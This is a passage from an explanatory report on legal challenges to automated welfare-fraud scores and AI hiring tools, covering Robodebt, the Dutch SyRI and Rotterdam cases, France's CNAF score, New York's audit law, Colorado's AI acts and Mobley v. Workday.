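These fines moved money from one part of the state to another and were far smaller than the compensation, which has run into billions of euros. The political consequences came from parliament. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers and officials, but also parliament for writing a harsh law and the courts for enforcing it strictly. The government resigned in January 2021, and wronged parents became entitled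 to at least €30,000 each. A second, longer parliamentary inquiry warned in February 2024 that a similar scandal could happen again.

The Dutch government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, with about 100 entries at first. Agencies joined voluntarily, so, as with other inventories, an agency that did not want attention could leave a system out. A full entry for the childcare model would have listed nationality among its data, and an outside lawyer could have objected to that immediately. Parents would have learned very little from an entry that read only "risk selection for benefits". The all-or-nothing rule might not have appeared in either entry, because it was an interpretation of the law and not part of the model.

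### What the inquiries could compel

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 380 notices demanding information or documents, received more than 958,000 documents from the government, and heard evidence from 115 witnesses. The commission could ask why officials had acted as they did, whereas the class action could succeed on its main claim by showing only that the government had taken money without a legal right to it. A party to a lawsuit can normally keep its legal advice confidential, and in Robodebt that advice was the best evidence of what officials knew.

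The Dutch committee also questioned ministers and officials under oath. One witness, tax authority lawyer Sandra Palmen, had written in a 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her advice was not followed, much like the Clayton Utz draft in Australia.

The inquiries' weakness was that they came late and depended on politicians. The Australian commission began in 2022, after a change of government and almost three years after *Amato*. It could recommend new laws and refer people for investigation, but it could not cancel a debt or order compensation. The lawsuits had already stopped averaging and forced the refunds. The inquiry's evidence then made a second, much larger settlement possible.

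### Whether a prior assessment would have helped

Canada's directive requires a department to consult its lawyers before it automates a decision. That requirement would not have been enough to stop Robodebt, because officials had consulted lawyers and then left the advice out of the cabinet proposal. They would probably have been as selective in filling in a questionnaire. The royal commission described design frameworks that were "missing or not followed", in a passage quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. A weak review can also make matters worse, as when the government used the Ombudsman's report to dismiss later criticism.

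A published assessment that included the formula would have had a better chance. Carney and others recognized the legal problem once they understood that the department was averaging annual income. An independent expert who saw the formula in 2015 could have raised the same objection before the first letters went out, although ministers would still have been free to ignore it.

Testing could have exposed the error too. In earlier years staff had established people's actual fortnightly earnings in thousands of files, so the department could have averaged those earnings and counted how often the result was a false debt. It didn't, and it launched the online system without properly evaluating its own pilots. But an accuracy test could not have settled the legal question, because the statute would still have required actual fortnightly income even if averaging had been nearly right for 95% of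 people. A department might then have treated a good test result as permission to proceed.

A rule on legal authority addresses that problem directly. The *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts Australia's federal bills, states that a system needs express legislative authority to make administrative decisions under legislation. If officials had followed such a rule in 2015, the government would have had to ask parliament to let it reassess past benefits by averaging. The royal commission thought this would certainly have met opposition. Parliament might still have agreed, and the debts would then have been lawful but just as unfair to the woman in the example.

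In the Netherlands, an assessment of the risk model would probably have caught the use of nationality, because a competent reviewer starts with the list of data a model uses. It would have been less likely to catch the recovery rule, which caused most of the harm and which the country's highest administrative court considered correct at the time. European law already required an assessment of the blacklist's risks, but the tax authority waited more than a year to ask its own data protection officer for advice on it. That delay accounted for €450,000 of the blacklist fine.

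## Welfare fraud scores in European courts, from 2020

Ten months before the Dutch parliamentary committee reported on the childcare benefits scandal, a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, another fraud system. The government lost mainly because it would not let anybody check how the system worked. The groups that sued did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone.

### SyRI: a legitimate aim and a secret model

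SyRI, short for "system risk indication", linked records from different public bodies to find people worth investigating for benefit, tax or employment fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) lists the 17 categories of data that the law allowed. They include work, taxes, property, housing, debts, pensions, fines, education funding, health insurance status and whether an immigrant had to take an integration course. The court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that the list left out.

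Two or more agencies would ask the minister for a SyRI project, usually in one neighborhood. A foundation that handles data for municipalities replaced names with codes and ran the records through a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more for less common ones, and anyone above a cutoff became a potential hit. One sign the government mentioned was claiming welfare as a single householder but a healthcare allowance as part of a couple. The foundation then restored the names of the hits, and analysts at the labor inspectorate decided whom to report. A risk report could stay on file for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it. The law did not require anyone to tell the person about the report.

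OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* describes nearly a decade of pilot projects run without a specific legal basis before the law took effect in 2014. In one project, which began in 2005 and covered 65 municipalities, officials compared welfare recipients' stated living situations with their water use.

The claimants relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life for a legitimate aim, such as the country's economic well-being, if the interference is necessary and proportionate. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. Nobody disputed the government's estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants objected that SyRI's projects had caught little fraud, but the judges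 held that the state did not have to prove in advance that the system worked.

Up to this point the court was about as lenient as the American judges in the teacher cases, but it still needed facts about the model to decide whether the intrusion was proportionate. The government said that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing records, and that the inspectorate had validated it. The government refused to reveal the model or the warning signs, saying that people could then adjust their behavior. The court said it therefore could not tell whether the government's description was correct.

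Because of the secrecy, the judges also could not rule out discrimination. Officials had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, and with so much data, a model's results could easily reflect poverty or an immigrant background. Review by analysts did not reassure the court, because outsiders could not see how the analysts made their choices. No independent reviewer had examined all the linked data together, because each agency judged only whether its own records were necessary.

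The court held that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal. The more general law on sharing data between agencies remained in force. The claimants won because the risk models were secret, but the judges refused to order their release, pointing to a separate procedure for such requests. The court faulted the law for providing neither insight into the models nor other safeguards to make up for the secrecy. It did not require full publication, so a confidential check by an independent body might have been enough.

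### What EU data protection law adds

The claimants also cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Governments can often still make such decisions, because national law can authorize them if it provides suitable safeguards.

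In *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice weakened agencies' usual defense that their software only advises and an official decides. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit rating company. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, the woman could not have obtained an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to do so.

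To challenge a welfare score under *SCHUFA*, a person must first show that being selected for an investigation affects them seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. The Hague court thought that a SyRI risk report had a significant effect on private life but left open whether Article 22 applied. The person must also show that officials rely heavily on the score, which is as hard for an outsider to establish as it was with OxRec.

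The GDPR also entitles people who face such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. Explaining how different data would have changed the outcome could help. For example, a benefits agency might tell a woman that her score was 61, that scores above 56 lead to an investigation, and that hers would have been 50 if her income records had matched.

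If a company claims that an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access. The GDPR also lets governments pass laws that restrict this right to protect important public interests, including social security, as long as the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

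Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. The organization does not have to publish the assessment. In the SyRI case, the Dutch government said it had assessed the SyRI law once and did not need to assess each project. The Hague court was not convinced, because that assessment predated the GDPR and the government had run only five projects since the SyRI law took effect. The EU's AI Act has since added separate duties for high-risk systems.

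### Inside Rotterdam's model

None of these rules gave outsiders a working model to test. Journalists obtained one from Rotterdam through public records requests and long negotiations. From 2017 to 2021, the city used machine learning to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking welfare rules, and on average it investigated the 1,000 with the highest scores. Some investigators visited homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes to see how many people lived there.

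*Suspicion Machines Methodology* explains how Braun, Constantaras and colleagues analyzed the model for Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, languages, neighborhood and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each of which used up to nine questions and was trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

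To isolate the effect of one characteristic, the journalists copied the data and changed only that characteristic. For example, they made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other. People were 1.25 times as likely to be placed in the high-risk group when listed as women as when listed as men. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be placed there as people with good Dutch. Parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. But when the journalists changed only parenthood, the factor for people with one child was 1.09, so most of the gap came from other characteristics common among parents. An invented migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

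These results show what raised the score, but not whether the higher scores were wrong. To check that, the journalists needed to know which people had broken the rules, but the city withheld this information on privacy grounds. If young people did break the rules more often, an accurate model would give them higher scores.

The training data gave good reason to doubt that the model's scores were reliable. Age affected the score more than anything else, yet the data contained only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the city's random checks. Many people in the data had come to the city's attention through anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups, so the model could have learned whom officials tended to investigate.

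The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. If random checks find a problem in 21% of cases, checks on people selected by the model would find one in about 32%, and roughly two in three investigations would find no problem. One expert who saw the performance curve called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but the result is weak for a system that sends investigators into people's homes.

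Rotterdam had written code to test its welfare fraud model for unequal treatment but confirmed that it had not used the code. The city suspended the model in 2021. Outside auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results, according to the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism. The city also said its own later assessments had found bias it could not remove.

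van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have identified such biases before using the model by examining its categories. That is true of the language variables, which were an obvious stand-in for ethnicity. The list of variables would not have revealed the 52 young people, or that being a woman raised the score more than a simple comparison of men and women suggested.

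### Amsterdam tests before it uses

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid these mistakes. The model would screen new welfare applications and send the doubtful ones to investigators, as caseworkers then did. It used 15 facts, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, age and nationality. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real problems.

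Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the algorithm's first version. Here, a flag is "wrong" if the application did not need investigating.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
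| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. As with COMPAS, the measures conflict because the recorded rates differ between the two groups. The table implies that the city's staff judged that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones needed investigating.

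The city chose to equalize the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But even if 14% of each group were wrongly flagged, applicants whose applications were in order would face about a 26% risk of being flagged if they were Dutch and 35% if they were not, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applications were in order. An applicant who had done nothing wrong might reasonably care more about this risk than about the measure the city equalized.

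To reduce the bias, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had found problems in 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western ones. Counting each non-Western problem case as 0.83 of a case and each Western one as 1.25 brings both totals to 50. Swapping these weights for the cases without problems also brings those totals to 50, so nationality and problems are no longer correlated in the training data. In the city's tests, this removed most of the gap by nationality. It also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

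The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the experiment. The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. But in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

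In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed: Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cutoff was too low, since more than half of the training cases had needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the cutoff could have reduced the number of flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

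The project's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, but in November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Stopping was reasonable, because the model had failed at its main purpose as well as at fairness. But the tests had also shown that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, and the city went back to relying on those caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the process, then postponed it several times.

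The public record of the experiment is incomplete. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national algorithm register marks the model as out of use and lists its impact assessments. The entry still describes the model as judging applications better than staff and treating most groups more equally, although the pilot had shown otherwise almost two years before the city last edited the entry in September 2025.

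### Access to code, data and results

A right to "transparency" can mean quite different things in these cases, depending on what an agency has to hand over.

| What outsiders get | What they can learn | What they still cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Code or scoring rules | Which facts count, and whether the program follows the law | How often it is wrong about real people |
| A trained model they can run | How changing one fact changes the score | Whether a higher score is justified |
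| Training data | Missing groups and skewed samples | Performance on new cases |
| Test results by group | Error rates and how they differ | Whether the agency calculated them correctly |

Rotterdam gave the journalists its code and later the trained model. It refused to release the training data but had accidentally included them in a file of charts. Amsterdam found a lawful way to give outsiders results without personal data. The journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on real cases and returned only totals. This method requires some trust in the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures. But the tests produced the error rates that were missing in Rotterdam.

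Spain's highest court has ruled on access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify as vulnerable consumers for a discount on their electricity bills. *Comentario de la Sentencia del Tribunal Supremo 1119/2025*, a legal commentary, reports that Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked the responsible ministry for the code after finding that the program was rejecting people who qualified. In 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results, but not the code, and two lower courts agreed that the code could stay secret.

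The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, issued on September 11, 2025, reversed this and held that the ministry must provide the code. The ministry had cited intellectual property and public security. The court treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration, so the government had to justify the secrecy. The specification alone would not reveal coding mistakes like the ones in Arkansas.

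BOSCO applies eligibility rules that are already public, so reading its code would help a fraudster little more than reading the regulation. Disclosing how a fraud score works is riskier, because its warning signs are not public and someone who knows them may be able to avoid them. The risk depends on the variable. People in Rotterdam could not change their age to lower their scores, but a person who knew that a certain mismatch between records triggered a SyRI report could try to remove the mismatch. Weights and cutoffs are more useful to a fraudster than a list of variables, and the current model is more useful than an old one. Agencies could therefore publish a good deal without giving fraudsters much help, and show the rest to a court or regulator.

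### The French family benefits score

The French case may test this argument directly. The CNAF, which runs France's family benefits, scores households every month to decide whose payments to check. On October 15, 2024, 15 organizations led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to overturn the agency's implicit refusal to withdraw the score. La Quadrature du Net's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2024) argues that the score has no proper legal basis, uses too much data, breaches Article 22 of the GDPR and discriminates. It claims, for example, that targeting single-parent families is direct discrimination against women.

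The CNAF had earlier told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. By 2025 it had an internal study, which the claimants obtained and gave to the court. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) states that the study recognized the algorithm's discriminatory effects. That is the claimants' reading, and the agency may dispute what the differences mean. But the study covers both the model in use since 2018 and its replacement, so the agency cannot easily claim that nobody had checked them for bias.

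The CNAF began using the replacement model in January 2026, after its new ethics committee had discussed it. The model leaves out gender and nationality. The CNAF published the model's source code on January 15. Five days later, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), the agency was still telling the court that the current code had to remain secret. That position is hard to understand unless the agency meant the older model. La Quadrature du Net asked for the older model on January 28 and had received no answer when it filed its next brief.

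Before it published the code, the CNAF had already disclosed some of what it knew about risk in ethics committee minutes (CNAF, 2025). The minutes discuss households that correct the income figures already filled in on their quarterly forms. A household that lowers the figure by €150 on at least two forms is 2.9 times as likely to fall into the group the model looks for. According to the minutes, such corrections are rare and mostly mistaken. Disclosing this might discourage false corrections, which would suit the agency, but it might also make honest people hesitate to correct real errors. That risk is a better argument for secrecy than the usual one about fraudsters.

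The agency's own advisers also warned, in ethics working group minutes published by the CNAF (2025), that a court could treat the score as an automated decision if it is decisive, even when a person is involved. They added that the agency will find it hard to avoid a debate about choosing people for checks at random. Random checks would catch fewer errors per visit if the model works, but they would spread the burden evenly and produce unbiased data for testing any later model.

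Ten more organizations joined the case in January 2026, bringing the total to 25. They want the Conseil d'État to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation would apply across the union. La Quadrature du Net's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) reported that written arguments would close at the end of January and that the group expected a public hearing in the spring. The case was still undecided in early February 2026.

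## Audits of hiring and employment tools, from 2021

In Rotterdam, Amsterdam and France, outsiders worked for years to get figures on how a fraud score treated different groups of people. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires employers to publish such figures every year for their hiring software. The law mainly covers private companies, but *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls it the most developed audit mandate among the American and European laws the paper compares. Colorado later passed a law requiring much more than an audit, but abandoned it before it took effect.

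### How New York's Local Law 144 works

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results online. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool and the qualifications or characteristics it assesses at least ten business days before using it. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

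The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer needs an audit if a score counts for 40% of a decision and two interviews count for 30% each, but not if the score and a single interview count for half each.

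The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to build or use the tool. A vendor may still arrange an audit and share it with its customers. Auditors normally use records of real applicants, which may come from several employers. If there are too few records, they may instead use test data, for which the city sets no standards.

The law doesn't define "employer", so it's unclear from the text whether it binds the city's own agencies. In AGORA, a database of AI laws, the entry *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* classifies the rule as applying primarily to the private sector. A separate 2022 law covers city agencies' algorithmic tools but doesn't require a bias audit.

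### Calculating the ratios

The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Suppose a tool screens 600 applicants, all of them Black or white:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 145 | 48.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 124 | 41.3% | 0.86 |
| White | 400 | 190 | 47.5% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 79 | 39.5% | 0.83 |
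| White men | 200 | 100 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 90 | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 34 | 34.0% | 0.68 |

The ratios for women and for Black applicants are both above the four-fifths threshold, but the ratio for Black women is 34 / 50 = 0.68, which is below it. An auditor who checked sex and race only as separate categories would have missed this, so the combined categories are one of the law's strengths.

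Combining sex with race or ethnicity also makes the groups small. In the city's example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as this group does, but must still report its size and selection rate.

Many tools give applicants a score and leave the cutoff to the employer. For these, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, then 4% of the women and 16% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

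### What the audit leaves out

New York City's law doesn't require employers to take any particular action in response to an audit, even if the result is bad, according to the official guidance, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). In the city's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", 75% of Hispanic men score above the median but only 25% of Asian women do, a ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result would still have to obey the ordinary discrimination laws, and the published ratio would be useful to anyone who wanted to sue.

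The audit also doesn't test validity. New York based the audit's calculation on the federal Uniform Guidelines but left out the guidelines' usual requirement to validate a test that produces a low ratio.

The audits leave out age and disability because the law takes its categories from a federal workforce report that covers only sex, race and ethnicity. There is a practical case for leaving out disability, since disabilities differ greatly and many applicants don't disclose them. Leaving out age is harder to justify, because an auditor who had applicants' ages could calculate the same ratio for people over and under 40.

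Employers can also avoid the audit by giving people a larger role in the decision, at least on paper. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, as was the case with Dutch probation officers. Software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite is also exempt, because those people haven't applied for the job. Such software can exclude people who never learn that there was a vacancy.

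*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool and how to interpret their findings. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also found problems with the law's data requirements, choice of groups and metrics. Their firm sells auditing services and had built software to help employers comply, so it knew the rules well but also stood to gain from broader ones.

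### Few published audits and weak enforcement

Two months after New York City began enforcing its AI audit law, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found only five companies that had posted audit results. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 audits after six months. For *Null Compliance*, published by Lucas Wright and colleagues in 2024, students checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

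The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have concluded that theirs didn't count because a recruiter made the decision. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from a violation, which is what Wright and colleagues meant by "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. An employer with a worse result has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, so the published audits are probably not a fair sample.

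In an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department enforcing the law had reviewed the postings of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

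The department mostly waited for complaints, and many would not have reached it. The city's information line, 311, misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. The official guidance also asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type and describe any notice they received. An applicant whose employer gave no notice, which is one of the main violations, is unlikely to know the tool's name or type. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of use counts as a separate violation.

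The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations would help most, because a posted summary does not show how recruiters use a score.

State auditors also examined the New York City government's own AI tools in 2026. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to declare which tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the March 2026 list was the longest so far.

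### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado passed a broader law in May 2024, covering AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care or government services. Companies that built or used these "high-risk" systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Companies that used them would also have needed a risk management program and an impact assessment every year.

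The assessment would have had to cover the system's purpose, its data, the risk of discrimination and the metrics used to judge its performance. It would therefore have come closer than New York's audit to evaluating whether a tool worked, although the company would have chosen the metrics. The attorney general could have demanded a copy, but the public would not have seen it.

Industry groups opposed Colorado's AI Act from the start. Levi and Ghaemmaghami summarize the objections in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*: the requirements were unworkable, would hold back innovation and would fall hardest on small companies. The last objection is the most convincing, since an assessment costs about as much to write for ten applicants as for ten thousand. The law partly addressed this objection by exempting many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from the heaviest duties.

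Supporters of audits wanted companies to look for discrimination before it harmed anyone. Rejected applicants usually can't look for it themselves. Experts cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) thought there had been few lawsuits over AI hiring partly because many applicants don't know that an employer used AI.

### The lawsuit and the repeal

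Colorado lawmakers postponed the act from February to June 2026, and the federal government joined the opposition. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order in which he singled out the Colorado law and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act, arguing that designing and training a model is expression protected by the First Amendment.

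On April 24, the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. The department argued, according to the law firm Proskauer, that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and on April 27 the court barred enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. That June, the department made a similar argument against the Uniform Guidelines.

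Lawmakers introduced a replacement on May 1 without waiting for that ruling, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. It had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. One of its main sponsors, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the 2024 act. The speed suggests that the lawsuit mattered, but Colorado had been trying to revise the act since 2024, so the companies' objections might have led to a weaker law even without the lawsuit.

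Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. The two acts compare as follows:

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Analysis | Yearly impact assessment and a risk management program | None |
| Notice before use | Required | Required, but a prominent public posting is enough |
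| After an unfavorable decision | Reasons, correction of wrong data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Records | Assessments and related records for at least three years | Records showing compliance for at least three years |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

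A company can obey the new law without measuring how accurate or biased its software is. People can correct facts such as a wrong employment date, but not "opinions, predictions, scores". But the law defines human review unusually well. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, consider the main evidence, know the principal factors behind the result, and not simply default to that result. Dutch probation officers, who couldn't see the reasons for a score, would have had trouble meeting that standard.

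The act also makes it harder for vendors to escape discrimination claims. Courts must divide fault between a tool's maker and its user, and a contract generally can't make one pay for the other's discrimination. Each violation of the act itself can cost up to $20,000.

The Colorado act's effect on government is uncertain. It covers decisions about "essential government services and public benefits", but it places its duties on any "person doing business in Colorado" and doesn't specify whether that includes a state agency, city or school district. The 2024 act had the same gap. If the phrase excludes public bodies, the coverage of benefits will matter mainly for contractors that run programs for them. The act also has an exception for fraud prevention technology, which could exempt a system like Michigan's MiDAS.

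The attorney general must issue rules on the explanations, corrections and human review by January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new act.

### California and Illinois amend their discrimination laws

California and Illinois added rules on automated systems to civil rights laws that already covered employers. Both states' laws expressly bind state agencies and local governments, so the new rules apply to public employers too. Neither state requires a regular audit.

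The California Civil Rights Council's regulations took effect on October 1, 2025. They confirm that an employer can break the state's discrimination law by using an automated system, and they require employers to keep the system's data, along with other personnel records, for at least four years. A rejected applicant who sues two years later should be able to obtain the scores and compare them across groups. New York's law has no comparable rule for the underlying data.

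The regulations don't require employers to test for bias, but courts may consider testing if a worker sues. Relevant evidence includes the quality, recency and scope of the testing, its results and the employer's response. An employer that found a ratio of 0.68 and changed its tool is in a better position than one that never tested, and an employer that found the same ratio and did nothing may be in the worst position of the three. Unlike New York's law, the regulations give employers a reason to act on test results, but they may also discourage nervous employers from testing.

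Under California's rules, a tool that measures reaction time, for example, may discriminate against people with certain disabilities, and the employer may need to offer an accommodation. This approach suits disability better than a ratio does, because the question is whether a particular person could do the job despite a poor test result.

Illinois amended its human rights law in 2024, with effect from January 1, 2026. The amendment bars employers from using AI in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and similar decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, even without intent. It also prohibits using zip codes as a stand-in for such groups and requires employers to notify workers when they use AI for these purposes. Workers can bring claims under the Illinois law, whereas Colorado's act is enforced by the attorney general alone. But they would usually need evidence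 of unequal results, which the amendment doesn't require anyone to produce.

### Mobley v. Workday: suing the vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, under federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability.

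Workday argued that it was not an employer in these cases. But the laws also cover an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor could be an agent if employers had delegated to its software the job of screening out applicants. The EEOC supported that theory at the time. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the ruling rested partly on a wish to avoid loopholes in liability.

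Because Title VII also covers public employers, the same reasoning should apply to a company that screens applicants for a city or school district. A vendor may be easier to sue than a state agency that uses its tool, because states are immune from most private suits for money under the federal age and disability laws.

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group. HR Dive reported that Workday later argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, citing two appeals courts that had said so. Lin let the claim proceed and in July 2026 refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to the chronology in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she allowed claims under California law to proceed because the alleged discrimination took place at Workday's headquarters there. Another surviving claim is that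 the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment history.

The plaintiffs have had less success getting Workday's own tests. Workday says it rigorously tests its products for bias. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege covered the test data, because lawyers had selected it and the purpose was legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to put their lawyers in charge of bias testing for this reason. A company that follows this advice can tell customers that it tests its software while withholding the results from people who sue it.

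Tests that a law requires a company to publish are harder to keep secret. Workday had to hand over the historical data used in its bias audits, according to PYMNTS's summary of another law firm's analysis. California's regulations also encourage disclosure, because an employer that wants credit for its testing will normally have to show the court what it found.

By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs had asked to represent nationwide classes on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings Workday made in response on November 10. The company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said that each customer chooses which features to turn on, and that for most of the 15,000 people there is no evidence its AI ever scored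 them.

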